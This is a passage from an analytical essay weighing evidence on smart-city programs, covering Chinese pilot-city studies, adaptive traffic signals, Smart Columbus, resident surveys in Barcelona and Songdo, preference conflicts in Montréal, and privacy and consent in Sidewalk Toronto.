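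Evidence from inside a project can shift an observer's beliefs much more than outcomes can. Suppose the claim is that a district failed because its planners ignored what residents needed, and the project's records show that the planners ordered all the equipment before asking any future residents about it. If such records turn up in 60% of the projects that failed for this reason and in 10% of those that failed for other reasons (these figures are also invented), the ratio is six. Even odds then become 6:1, or 86%, which is a larger shift than the hundred outcomes produced.

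Some details of a failed project reveal little about why it failed. Empty apartments, for example, are likely whether planners misjudged what people wanted or a financial crisis kept buyers away, so they barely help distinguish the two explanations. Evidence is more useful when it would be likely under one explanation and surprising under the other. Such evidence is also more useful than a count of failures for thinking about AI, because it helps explain why a district failed and a count does not. Someone who knows the cause can ask whether an AI-run service would have the same problem.

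### China's smart-city pilots

Researchers in China have tried to measure what smart-city programs do to whole cities. The housing ministry named its first batch of pilot smart cities in late 2012 and added two more by 2014. Since it did not pick every city, researchers can compare the pilots with the rest, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (pilots after − pilots before) − (others after − others before)

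Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air pollution index falls from 60 to 45 in the pilot cities and from 58 to 50 in the others. The pilots improved by 15 points, but the others improved by 8 without the program, so the estimated effect is 7 points. This assumes that the pilots would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other cities. In practice, researchers make this comparison with a regression that also adjusts for other influences. *Does new infrastructure improve public health?* follows the health of individual people and uses a regression to remove lasting differences between cities and changes that affected every city in a given year.

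Most of the reported results are favorable. *Spatial Effect of Digital Economy on Particulate Matter 2.5* links the pilots to less fine-particle pollution, though only "to some extent". *Smart city construction and new-type urbanization quality improvement* reports a gain on an index of how well cities are developing. In *Has the green total factor productivity increased in the early stage*, Wan and Cui (2025) cite an estimate that smart cities raise innovation by 17–19% and write that most studies find gains in green productivity, which is output relative to the labor, capital and energy a city uses, adjusted downward for pollution.

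Their own result is less favorable. In the three batches of pilots from 2013 to 2019, green productivity fell at first and rose only later, which they attribute to the resources used to build data centers and networks. They also report that each 1% increase in technical efficiency in the later stages raised green productivity by 47.3%, which is hard to believe. They may have meant 0.473%.

A bigger worry is how the government chose the pilot cities. *Does Smart City Construction Reduce Haze Pollution?* calls the program a good natural experiment because the cities were not chosen at random. That is a reason to be careful, since officials may have picked cities that were already improving. *Assessing the impact of urban planning policies on renewable energy* addresses this by pairing each pilot with a similar city, which cut its sample from 285 cities to 187. Pairing can only correct for differences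 that someone has measured, so it would miss something like a mayor's ambition.

Many of the cities were also in other government programs, for low-carbon development, innovation or flood-absorbing "sponge" construction. The urbanization study still found a gain after adjusting for those three. But pilot status also brings subsidies and tax breaks, so a city might do better because of the money rather than the sensors. Factories may also move, and Wan and Cui describe polluting firms relocating from smart cities to places with looser rules. If a factory moves from a pilot city to a comparison city, pollution falls in the first and rises in the second. The estimated effect includes both changes, although the country's air is no cleaner.

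Cities joined at different times, so the usual regression partly uses those that joined early as a comparison for those that joined later. This can distort the result if the effect of joining changes over time, as Wan and Cui think it does.

Researchers also disagree about which cities to count as smart. The ministry sometimes chose only a district or county within a city. The haze researchers dropped such cities, while *The impact of smart city construction (SCC) on pollution emissions (PE)* compares 93 pilot cities with 117 others. *Smart city and earnings management*, a study of how companies adjust their reported profits, uses two definitions, and the stricter one counts a city only if all of it was in the program. That definition excludes Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba's City Brain, because only one of its districts was in the program.

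These studies make it less likely that smart-city programs are harmful in general. They are weak evidence that the software caused the benefits, and they provide no evidence about cities built from scratch.

### What happened at the traffic lights

Traffic signals are easier to test. Engineers can time journeys within weeks, and they can see what changes when they switch a system off. They rarely switch one off, partly because doing so with a new system looks foolish to the public, as the US Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* explains. Most evaluators instead compare traffic before and after installation, often several months apart, and traffic changes for other reasons in the meantime.

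The old timings matter even more. Some evaluators who compared an adaptive system with badly outdated timings have reported 90% fewer stops, while those who compared one with recently optimized timings usually found modest gains. Percentages can also mislead. Cutting a 10-second delay to 5 seconds is a 50% improvement but saves each driver 5 seconds, while cutting a 100-second delay to 80 is a 20% improvement and saves each driver 20 seconds.

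Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them, so it is a level-two system rather than a strictly adaptive one. Boston's engineers adopted its recommendations at 114 intersections, and the city evaluated the results with the traffic-data company INRIX. Delay at newly retimed intersections fell by an average of 13.5%, and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

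Google did not measure this alone, which makes the measurements more credible, but the city was its partner and had a reason to want good news. The program also targets congestion hotspots. Places chosen when their traffic is at its worst tend to improve somewhat without intervention, and the announcement gives no figures for similar intersections that the city left unchanged.

Google says Green Light has the "potential" to reduce stops by up to 30%. That figure came from 70 intersections, most of them without adaptive signals, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* The article also describes a rival tool by the traffic engineer Henry Liu, which cut stops by as much as 30% in Birmingham, Michigan. Liu puts little weight on his own result because the town's lights had been timed using old traffic counts. More cities are still joining Green Light. Vancouver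 began a pilot in July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. The pilot costs the city nothing, so its decision to join is weak evidence of how large it expects the benefits to be.

Surtrac, which Carnegie Mellon University built for Pittsburgh, has more authority. A computer at each intersection groups approaching cars into clusters and calculates the order of green lights that would delay them least. It can revise this schedule every second, and it sends neighboring intersections a forecast of how many cars are coming. Surtrac is at level four because the ordinary signal controller still enforces the minimum and maximum green times.

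In *SURTRAC* (2013), Smith, Barlow and colleagues tested their own traffic-signal system at nine intersections. They drove twelve routes through the area three times in each of four periods of the day, first in March 2012 with the old signals and again in June with Surtrac, and added one Friday rush hour under each system. Travel time fell by about 26% and waiting by 41%, but four of the twelve routes got worse during the morning rush. The team also reported a 21% cut in emissions, which they calculated from fuel use rather than measured at the tailpipe.

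The sample was small, at about two dozen drives, and Surtrac's developers evaluated their own system, which is not ideal. However, the previous signal timings at eight of the nine intersections were only about a year old, so Surtrac was not being compared with timings neglected for decades. The U.S. Department of Transportation repeats figures of 40% less waiting and 20% lower emissions, but these come from the same pilot and are not independent confirmation.

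Researchers later ran a stronger test at 23 Pittsburgh intersections by comparing traffic with Surtrac on and off, although Surtrac's developers helped collect the data. With Surtrac on, cars stopped less often, journey times were more predictable, and rush-hour traffic moved faster in one direction, but midday traffic on one street was slower. These results are more mixed than the pilot's, but they support the basic claim that the system helps.

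The evidence for Hangzhou's City Brain is weaker. City officials said Hangzhou went from among the three most congested cities in China in 2015 to 48th within a year of the project's start, according to China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018). Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports that the city fell from fifth in 2016 to 57th in 2018. But the mapping company AutoNavi ranked it eighth for 2016, in a list reported by SHINE's *City makes congestion list*. Alibaba, which built City Brain, owns AutoNavi, as the South China Morning Post's *At 20km/h you are moving only slightly faster than a donkey* points out.

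A city's rank can also improve because traffic elsewhere got worse, or because the list grew. AutoNavi ranked 60 cities for 2016 and 100 on another occasion. Hangzhou was extending its metro and restricting car use in the same years, which would have helped with or without City Brain. Speed is a better measure than rank, but the reported figures differ. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* claims that traffic in the Xiaoshan district became 15% faster, while a China Daily report from December 2017 gives 11%. A gain of about that size is believable, but most of the evidence comes from the company or the city.

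Simple arithmetic can expose some weak claims. On a fixed route, travel time is distance divided by speed, so a given increase in speed implies a specific reduction in travel time. Surtrac's developers reported 34% higher speed, which implies about 25% less travel time, and they found 26%. For AI-controlled signals in Beijing, ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* reports 15.6% higher speed and 32.5% less travel time, but that speed increase would shorten a journey by only 13.5%. The two figures may come from different roads, but without an explanation they should not be quoted together as one result.

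### Narrow tasks and whole-city plans

Adaptive traffic signals look more successful than cities built from scratch, which is plausible because a signal system has one main job and engineers can see within weeks whether it is doing it. If it fails, they can go back to the old timings. A whole-city plan may need housing, transport, energy and software to work at the same time. As an invented example, suppose a plan depends on 20 systems, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work is only 36%. A city that installs the same systems separately can expect 19 to work on average, and it keeps their benefits even if the others fail.

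Comparing narrow projects with broad ones is not entirely fair, because their standards of success differ. A traffic-signal project succeeds if it cuts delay by a tenth, whereas The Line had to house a huge population in a desert. Also, no one has drawn a random sample of both kinds of project and compared their results.

Narrow systems also fail, usually in less newsworthy ways. In an older survey published by the US National Academies, 27% of the agencies using adaptive traffic signals said they would not install the same system again, mostly because of its running costs. Some had switched theirs off after budget cuts, after construction crews removed the sensors, or because they saw no benefit.

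In that survey, about 90% of agencies with 50 or more adaptive intersections would choose the same system again, compared with 47% of those with fewer, probably because the larger ones had more trained staff and more attention from the vendor. A city can therefore carry out a narrow task on a large scale. Making many different tasks depend on one another seems more dangerous, which fits Flyvbjerg and colleagues' explanation for the worst IT overruns.

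The UAE plans to move half of its federal services to agentic AI. If each agency automates its own work and can return to the old procedure without disturbing the others, the plan will be more like a large network of traffic signals. But if the agencies come to depend on one another's agents through the shared FedAI platform, it will be more like the IT projects in which one fault caused many others.

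## Whether residents needed what was built

Drivers have to obey an adaptive traffic signal, so it has users from its first day, but people use a travel app or an information kiosk only if they prefer it to what they already do. Many of the services that smart cities offered directly to residents were voluntary, like the app and the kiosk. People can need a service they never use, or ask for one they later ignore, so the common criticism that these services failed because nobody needed them is not as simple as it sounds.

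### Need, demand and stated preference

A need is something whose absence harms a person, whether or not they ask for it. Demand is what people use or buy at a given price, with the money and alternatives they have. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

What people need can differ from what they pay for and from what they say they want. Suppose a man with kidney failure has to reach a dialysis clinic three times a week, but the only taxi costs $40 and he can't pay. He needs the ride but adds nothing to demand. If the city asks his neighbors whether they would like a self-driving shuttle, most may say yes, because the answer commits them to nothing, and then keep driving their own cars. The city would have built what people said they wanted, but the shuttle would run empty, and the man would still have no ride if its route missed the clinic.

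Apartment sales can also overstate demand for the technology built into the apartments. Buyers in Songdo paid for apartments with built-in home controls, but the residents whom researchers interviewed there made little use of them, so the sales were evidence of demand for the apartments rather than for the controls.

City governments usually justify public spending on these projects by citing a need, such as poor access to jobs or doctors. Afterwards they tend to report downloads or satisfaction scores, which are easier to collect but may have little to do with that need.

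### Starting from the technology

Planners often misjudge what residents need because they start with a technology. They or their funders choose something like a self-driving shuttle, then look for a problem it could solve. They usually find a real one, such as slow buses in a poor neighborhood, and assume that people with that problem will use the technology. This assumption is easy to overlook because everyone agrees that the problem exists.

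An invented example shows how much that assumption can hide. Suppose 10,000 residents have trouble getting across town, and the city offers them a trip-planning app. For 40% of them, the trouble is that they don't know the connections. The other 60% know the route perfectly well, but the bus is slow or stops running at nine. Of the 40%, three in ten hear about the app. Half of those have a suitable phone and a payment card, and a fifth of that half like the app better than the map they already use. The number of users is

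10,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 120

Advertising and better design could raise the share of people who hear about the app and like it, but neither would help the 6,000 people whose bus is slow or has stopped running. A planner who had first asked those people about their journeys might have spent the money on a later bus.

Starting from a technology is sometimes reasonable, because surveys are a poor guide to demand for unfamiliar products. Few people were asking for a smartphone before they had seen one. But customers can decline to buy a phone they don't want, and the company bears the loss, whereas taxpayers have already paid for a city's technology by the time it proves unwanted.

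### Smart Columbus

Columbus, the capital of Ohio, is the best-documented American case. In 2016 it won the Smart City Challenge, a federal contest that by design started with the technology, inviting mid-sized cities to show what self-driving vehicles, connected vehicles and sensors could do for them. The US Department of Transportation gave $40 million, and the family foundation of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $10 million for electric vehicles. City, county and state governments added $19 million, according to *Columbus Delivers Community Impact Through the Smart City Challenge* (2021), a statement by Smart Columbus, the organization that ran the program.

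The city tied the technology to a serious problem. Many projects went to Linden, a neighborhood that had suffered decades of redlining (banks' refusal to lend in mostly Black districts) and been cut off by new highways. Smart Columbus called mobility "the great equalizer of the 21st century".

The program began with 15 projects and finished with eight. A site visit or a few phone calls might have revealed the obstacles to some of the ideas. WOSU, the local public radio station, reported in *Columbus' Smart City Challenge Ends With Successes And Shortfalls* that the city planned a self-driving shuttle from Linden to the jobs and shops around Easton, then dropped it because the vehicle was too slow to cross a main road safely. A plan to link trucks electronically into convoys attracted little interest.

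The table lists the eight projects that remained. Its figures come from Smart Columbus, WOSU, the program's final report and *Five Years Later, 'Smart Cities Challenge' Promise Unfulfilled* (Brasuell, 2021), which summarizes an assessment by Wired.

| Project | What it offered | Recorded use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linden LEAP | A self-driving neighborhood shuttle | Passengers for 15 days, then nearly 130,000 meals and 15,000 masks |
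| Pivot | An app to plan and pay for trips by bus, taxi, scooter and more | About 1,100 downloads and 447 trips |
| Mobility hubs | Six sites with kiosks, and bike or scooter stations at some | Eight trips planned at the kiosks in nine months |
| ParkColumbus | An app to find and pay for parking | More than 30,000 downloads |
| Connected vehicles | Radio links between cars and 85 intersections | More than 1,000 vehicles; over 200 owners later removed the equipment |
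| WayFinder | Transit directions for people with cognitive disabilities | 31 people and 82 trips in a year |
| Prenatal rides | On-demand transport for pregnant women | A trial with 143 women |
| Operating system | A public store of city data | More than 2,000 data sets, downloaded over 220,000 times |

People planned eight trips across all six kiosks, or about one for every seven months that a kiosk stood on the street. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) puts the price of the hubs at $1.33 million, including a year of operation. Dividing that price by eight would be misleading, because Columbus got the kiosks free through an existing advertising contract, and people may have used the kiosks' Wi-Fi without planning a trip. The trip-planning function was still close to useless in those months, most likely because anyone with a phone already had a map.

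ParkColumbus had about 27 times as many downloads as Pivot. Drivers downtown have to pay for parking anyway, and ParkColumbus made that easier, whereas using Pivot meant adopting a new habit. The city had promised better transport to people cut off from jobs and doctors, but its most popular app helped people who already had a car.

People can need a service they rarely use. The 31 people who tried WayFinder took fewer than three trips each in a year, but on those trips they rode the bus alone instead of waiting for a caregiver to drive them. Even three trips may matter a great deal to someone who has never traveled alone, but a count of trips would weigh them the same as three trips by a commuter trying out a scooter.

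Smart Columbus also reported a much larger benefit for Linden. Travelers starting from its transit center could reach at least 20,000 more jobs and 3,000 more healthcare services within 30 minutes than with the older trip-planning tools. These figures estimate where people could go if they used the new options. People took 447 trips on Pivot, so few can have reached a job that way.

### The shuttle and the pandemic

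The Linden shuttle began carrying passengers in February 2020 at an average of four miles an hour, a brisk walking pace. After 15 days it braked suddenly and threw a rider, who went to the hospital. The city stopped the service. The shuttle later returned, but only to carry food and masks from a community center to households in need.

The shuttle's meal deliveries during the emergency met a real need and were the best thing it did. They are weak evidence for the value of self-driving technology, because an ordinary van could have carried the same meals faster. The shuttle was useful mainly because the city already had it when the emergency came, which is a fair argument for keeping spare vehicles.

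The pandemic is also the best defense of the projects with poor figures elsewhere. The kiosk count runs from July 2020 to March 2021, when many people were avoiding buses and had little reason to travel. Few of them would have used even a very good trip planner, so the low use of Pivot and the kiosks is weak evidence that residents didn't need them. Use in the years after riders returned would be a better test.

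Other setbacks had nothing to do with the virus. The shuttle accident came before the lockdowns, and the road on the way to Easton would have been just as hard to cross in a normal year. People still used the parking app even though the pandemic had emptied downtown too, but some of them may have downloaded it before the pandemic.

Mayor Andrew Ginther defended the program as an experiment. He told WOSU that Columbus had agreed to be the country's laboratory and expected to "try lots of things that were not going to work". That is reasonable, since the federal government wanted to learn from one city before others spent money. But an experiment has to be set up so that people can learn from its failures. For most of the projects, Columbus counted users and asked their opinions, but had no comparison group to show what residents would have done without the project.

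### A trial of rides for pregnant women

The prenatal project did have a comparison group, and it also started closer to what residents needed. Central Ohio has one of the highest infant mortality rates in the United States, and some women miss appointments because they have no car. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, already paid for rides to the doctor, but they could be slow and unreliable. Smart Columbus writes in *Prenatal Trip Assistance* that it chose its improvements after hearing from pregnant women and new parents, and after an assessment by Sidewalk Labs, the company behind the Toronto plan.

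Lynch, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Access to rideshare and satisfaction, prenatal healthcare utilisation, and preterm delivery*, randomly assigned 143 pregnant women on Medicaid to either keep the usual rides or order rides on demand through an app. The app group could also ride to a grocery store, food bank or pharmacy.

Among women with the new service, 83.8% were somewhat or very satisfied with their transport, compared with 68.8% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, was 0.5 to 29 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny or very large.

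According to preliminary figures from Smart Columbus, the median woman with the new ride service took 19 trips during pregnancy and the eight weeks after birth, compared with two for the median woman with the usual service. Some of that gap exists because only women with the new service could use the rides for shopping. The trial changed the booking method and the permitted destinations together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the app and how much from paying for trips to the supermarket.

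The project was justified by the need for healthier births, but it is unclear whether it helped. The share of women with adequate prenatal care was 2 percentage points higher with the new service, but the interval runs from 14 points lower to 18 points higher. Preterm births, those before 37 weeks, were about 4 percentage points less common, with an interval from 17 points lower to 9 points higher. Both intervals include a large benefit, no effect and some harm.

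A trial this small could hardly have settled the matter. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates with the old and new service, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the customary level of significance. To detect a fall in preterm births from 14% to 10%, which would be a major achievement, researchers would need about 1,030 women in each group. Lynch and colleagues called their study a pilot, and that is how it should be read.

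Other research gives little reason to assume that rides alone improve care. *Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation*, a review of such programs, includes a trial in which 394 adults on Medicaid were eligible for free rideshare trips to their clinic and 392 were not. Both groups missed 36.5% of their appointments. A smaller observational study by the same lead author had a much better result. The share of appointments kept rose from 54% to 68% among patients offered rides and fell from 60% to 51% among the rest, a relative gain of 23 points. This conflict is a reason to be cautious about evaluations without a proper control group. Another review, *Transportation Barriers to Prenatal Care Among Black/African Americans*, finds that there is still limited evidence that such transport increases the use of prenatal care.

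People may sincerely say that transport keeps them from medical appointments and still miss one when offered a free car, because they can't leave work or have nobody to look after their other children. Asking residents what they need is much better than starting with a shuttle, but their answers may be incomplete.

### The $173 million

Smart Columbus claims that spending under the federal award added $173.39 million to the metropolitan area's output and created 2,366 jobs. The output figure is about two and a half times the full $69 million in grants and local money. On a later page, *Smart City Initiatives*, the organization still credits its modernization work with $173 million since 2016, and writes that it now picks projects with "a clear current need".

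Researchers at Ohio State University produced the estimate with a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations for how households, firms and governments in a region buy from and sell to one another. They solved for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, once with the smart-city program and once without it. The difference in output between the two is the program's estimated effect.

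According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary (2022), the costs of the program and of each project were key inputs to the model. In the short-run part, which covers 2017 to 2021, the city pays engineers and contractors, who spend their wages locally, and output rises. A kiosk therefore adds the same amount however many people use it. The researchers also modeled long-run gains that depend on use, such as higher productivity and changes in how people travel. Smart Columbus quotes one total and attributes it to "investments from the implementation" of the award, which sounds mostly like the effect of spending.

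Federal taxpayers across the country also paid for the $40 million, and a similar gain would have appeared in another finalist city if it had won. The estimate may be a good measure of what a federal grant does for a local economy, but it provides almost no evidence that people in Linden needed kiosks.

### What residents of Barcelona and Songdo used

Residents might use smart-city systems more where they are permanent than in Columbus, which ran a five-year demonstration. *Measuring Citizens-Centric Smart City* (2021) reports a face-to-face survey of 421 people in Barcelona, which added technology to old neighborhoods, and 522 in Songdo. Interviewers questioned them between July 2018 and January 2019, all within two kilometers of the main smart-city projects.

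| | Barcelona | Songdo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard of a smart city or a similar term | 73% | 84% |
| Had used any of the services | 50% | 38% |
| Average number of services, among users | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Songdo's residents knew more about smart cities than Barcelona's did, but used their city's projects less. In both places, at least half the people living or spending time beside the showpiece projects had never knowingly used one. Some may have benefited without knowing it. People in Barcelona were nearly unaware of the city's control centers and its energy and traffic management, but could still have benefited from them, as drivers do from well-timed traffic lights. The figures are better evidence about apps and screens, because people benefit from those only if they choose to use them.

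In Songdo, the little-known services included online air-quality readings, screens with local news, and a safety service for elderly people living alone. The survey covered only people aged 20 to 65, so it left out most of the people the safety service was for, and respondents' low awareness of it doesn't show that it was unwanted. An average over all residents also can't show whether a service is needed, because one that 2% of them use could be a waste of money or could be keeping that 2% alive.

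In both cities, users' satisfaction was most closely linked to how easy the services were to find and reach. Satisfaction also varied with age, gender and income in Barcelona, but in Songdo those characteristics dropped out of the statistical model and the perceived quality of the service mattered instead. The researchers infer that an established city should fit its services to its residents, while the planners of a new one have to guess what future residents will want.

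This is sensible advice, but the evidence for the contrast is thin. The researchers removed variables from each city's model until the rest were statistically significant, which can exaggerate differences between two samples of about 200. They also ranked influences by statistical significance rather than size. Because they analyzed only people who had used the services, the results can't explain why so many others never did.

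### When residents want different things

Even a planner who knows what each resident wants may find that no single design suits them all. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, studied this problem in Montréal over three years of work with community groups. Interviews with 28 residents produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming, which Mushkani grouped under the criteria of accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity.

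When residents rated photographs of streets, their ratings for practicality and aesthetics had a correlation of −0.05, so knowing that a street was practical was little help in guessing whether people found it attractive. To produce a single "street quality" score, someone would have to decide how to weigh beauty against convenience. Different groups of residents also rated the same streets differently. Discussion brought them closer on some points, but *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), reports that disagreement remained and that people agreed more about visible features than about whether a place was inclusive.

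Residents can all want safe public spaces but disagree about what makes them safe. When Mushkani's team used an AI image generator to draw safe public spaces, the generator sometimes added police or security guards. Some residents would feel safer with officers there, but those from groups that the police stop more often would feel less safe.

The team also tried to train the image generator on residents' preferences. Eighteen people compared pairs of pictures on three criteria at a time, with the option of choosing neither. Training required a single winner for each comparison, so the team discarded the neutral answers and took a majority vote across the three criteria. If a resident found one picture safer but the other more comfortable and more inviting, the second picture won and the training data did not include the resident's concern about safety.

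Later, 25 residents judged the results in 2,100 new comparisons. They preferred the trained model's picture in 33.3% and the original model's in 14.3%, and chose neither in 52.4%. The trained model's win rate is 70% if the neutral answers are ignored, but residents did not prefer its picture in two comparisons out of three. Mushkani argues that the neutral answers are also evidence, because they show where the question has no definite answer. Some surely do, but neutral answers were more common when the two pictures looked alike or the description was vague, so many probably meant only that residents had little basis for choosing.

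Mushkani proposes that cities keep a public register of which criteria residents have agreed to measure and which remain disputed. A standing panel of residents would update it, and a council committee would approve any wider use of the AI system. This would be slower than computing one score, but it would make it harder for a city to pass off a political choice as a measurement.

### Consulting everyone by machine

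A defender of AI-run services can reply that most of these mistakes happened because planners didn't ask residents what they needed. Columbus could not afford to interview everyone in Linden in 2016. An AI system can now talk with every willing resident in their own language and at any hour, follow up on vague answers, and summarize the results within a day. With such a system, the planners would probably have learned about the phones that made the kiosks pointless, and perhaps about the late buses and the missing childcare.

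This is a good reply to the charge that planners build things nobody asked for, but it doesn't fully establish what residents need. A conversation with a machine still collects stated preferences, so a city would have to check them against what people do, ideally in a trial like the one with the pregnant women. People who distrust the city may not answer at all, and officials often know least about their needs.

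Planners may also be tempted to predict residents' answers instead of asking for them. Mushkani's team trained a model on 120 street photographs rated by 12 residents, then used it to score 45,000 images from across Montréal. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in ratings of photographs it had not seen, which is a strong result, but those ratings came from the same 12 people. Because the city-wide map is based on so few people's opinions, Mushkani restricts its use to planning and auditing.

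Even if all of this goes well and the city learns exactly what everyone wants, it may still not know what to do. Suppose three equally large groups of residents disagree about how to use a strip of road. Drivers want parking most, then café tables, then a cycle lane. Café owners want tables, then the cycle lane, then parking. Cyclists, many of whom also drive, want the cycle lane, then parking, then tables. Two-thirds of residents prefer parking to tables, two-thirds prefer tables to the cycle lane, and two-thirds prefer the cycle lane to parking, so whatever the city builds, two-thirds would rather have a particular alternative.

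Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. More interviews can't solve it, because the city already knows every resident's ranking. The city could ask how strongly people feel and add up the answers, but that requires comparing one person's annoyance with another's. It could also favor the group with the fewest alternatives, or let the council vote. These rules can lead to different streets, and residents who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which rule is fair.

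AI could also help here by suggesting options that nobody had considered. For example, allowing parking in the morning and tables in the evening might satisfy two of the groups. Such suggestions would be useful to a planner with a thousand conflicts to resolve. Where no compromise exists, someone has to choose the rule. If the council chooses, voters can remove it. But a system that combines thousands of interviews into one list of "what residents want" may make that choice itself. It is then setting the objective, which is level five, even if its official job is only to write the summary.

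## Privacy and consent in public space

A street camera records everyone who walks past it, so people can't opt out by ignoring it, as they could with the trip-planning kiosks in Columbus. Someone other than the people recorded therefore has to give permission for the camera, and it is not obvious who can. Sidewalk Labs faced disputes over this question in Toronto until it withdrew its plan for the waterfront, and such disputes are now one of the main reasons American cities give for canceling license plate camera contracts.

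### Why consent fails on a street

A person can consent to data collection only if they know what a device records and why, can refuse without losing much, and can change their mind later. An app can roughly meet those conditions. For example, residents consent once before Abu Dhabi's AutoGov renews their licenses, and they can choose to renew manually instead.

A city that puts cameras on lampposts records passersby without asking them. It could put up a sign explaining what it records, but a pedestrian who reads the sign and objects can only turn around. The law professor Botero Arcila, in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, argues that agreement given under those conditions isn't voluntary, because refusing means giving up access to streets and parks. Children can't give valid consent. Drivers have less choice than pedestrians because, although drivers can leave a phone at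 home, the law requires them to display a license plate.

A better consent form wouldn't make street cameras consensual, because a camera usually records everyone or no one. Suppose 1,000 people pass a camera each day and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to be recorded. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the camera would almost never run if a single refusal switched it off, and there would be little point in asking if refusals had no effect.

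The law often doesn't require consent for collecting data in public space. Under European data protection law, an operator can rely on the public interest or its own "legitimate interest" instead, and Botero Arcila considers both too vague to prevent harmful uses reliably. American courts generally hold that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public. Canada's Supreme Court is more flexible. In a 2019 case about a teacher who secretly filmed students, it ruled that privacy also depends on what people are doing and how someone records them. Botero Arcila notes that courts have yet to extend this reasoning to sensors in cities.

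### What authorization and anonymization protect

If individuals can't decide, an elected body can decide for them. Under collective authorization, a city council or legislature debates in public what a device may record, for what purpose, and how long the operator may keep the data. The council can later cancel the system, and voters can replace the council. This gives the community control over its streets but doesn't protect a minority from the majority. A council could vote to put every camera in one poor neighborhood whose residents cast a tenth of the votes. Those residents would need constitutional rights or a privacy law that limits what a majority may approve.

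Anonymization means removing whatever would identify a person. A camera that counts cyclists, sends the total to the city and immediately deletes the pictures reveals almost nothing about any one cyclist. Data that follow the same person from place to place are much harder to anonymize. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who knew where a neighbor had been on four occasions could probably find the neighbor's record, even without a name on it, and see where else the neighbor had gone.

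Data can harm people even when nobody can trace it to an individual. If a sensor shows that a dozen people sleep in a square, the city can remove the benches without learning who those people are. Data protection law mostly covers personal data, so it can leave this kind of harm unaddressed, as Botero Arcila points out. A council could forbid such a use when it authorizes the sensor, but only if it anticipated that use.

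### How purposes spread

Authorization loses much of its value if the purpose can change afterward. Function creep is the use of data or equipment for purposes a public body didn't approve. It happens easily because the budget for the first purpose already covers the equipment. Suppose a council spends $300,000 a year on cameras to find stolen cars. Using them to chase unpaid parking fines might cost another $5,000. The council would never have bought the cameras for parking fines, but now the extra use costs little and may need only a change of settings, so nobody puts it to a vote. After five or six such changes, the city has a system that its council never approved as a whole.

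People who accepted a technology for one purpose haven't accepted it for another, and may not know its use has changed. This is a problem even when the new use is good. Columbus, for example, turned its idle shuttle into a meal-delivery service, and few people would object if police used a traffic camera to find a missing child.

European law tries to prevent function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is used for another without approval. Its rule of purpose limitation requires operators to have a separate legal basis for each kind of use. That rule is hard to reconcile with smart-city platforms, which are useful largely because they combine data from several departments. It would be even harder to reconcile with societal optimization. A system that plans buses, clinics and housing together would make better plans if it could use medical records to choose bus routes, so function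 creep would be routine unless someone had approved each combination.

### Sidewalk Toronto

Toronto's eastern waterfront is about 800 acres of mostly vacant land. In 2001 the governments of Canada, Ontario and Toronto set up a corporation, Waterfront Toronto, to redevelop it. The governments appointed the corporation's board but did not make its routine decisions, and the freedom-of-information laws that bind governments did not cover it. By 2017 the corporation needed money because its government funding was ending.

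On March 17, 2017, Waterfront Toronto issued a request for proposals for an "innovation and funding partner" for Quayside, a twelve-acre site near downtown. *Urbanism Under Google* (Goodman and Powles, 2019) reports that companies had six weeks to respond, an unusually short time, and that six did. Waterfront Toronto invited three of them to a second round without input from city staff, then chose Sidewalk Labs. Waterfront Toronto had first contacted Sidewalk Labs in June 2016, almost nine months before the request, though it seems to have approached other firms as well.

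Sidewalk Labs offered $50 million, and its proposal covered the whole waterfront, not just Quayside. The company wanted sensors in walls and concrete, robots carrying rubbish through underground tunnels, and thermostats that would predict when people were at home.

The two sides set out their relationship in a framework agreement dated October 16, 2017. Waterfront Toronto's board had only days to consider it, and the prime minister, the premier of Ontario and the mayor were already scheduled to announce the deal. One board member, Julie Di Lorenzo, voted against it, another abstained and two were absent. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the project the next day. The partners kept the agreement secret except for a short summary, and most of Toronto's city councilors had not seen it months later. The partners did not replace it with a more detailed, public agreement until July 31, 2018.

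In October 2018, Sidewalk Labs published a plan under which nobody would own the "urban data" that sensors collected in Quayside, and an independent body, later named the Urban Data Trust, would control its use. A company that wanted to mount a camera on a corner to count cyclists, for example, would first send the trust an assessment of the camera's purpose and risks. Under its charter, the trust would consider whether the use benefited the community, protected privacy, and encouraged innovation and investment. If the trust agreed, the company could install the camera, and the de-identified counts would be free for anyone to use. Sidewalk Labs would have to apply in the same way.

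This was a serious attempt to fill a gap, since few cities make private companies explain their sensors to anyone, and Botero Arcila thinks it followed the best ideas of the time. But she knows of no such body that had worked where sensors are everywhere. The charter's aims could also conflict. A profitable new service might need the data that residents wanted to keep private, and an unelected body would have to decide which aim came first.

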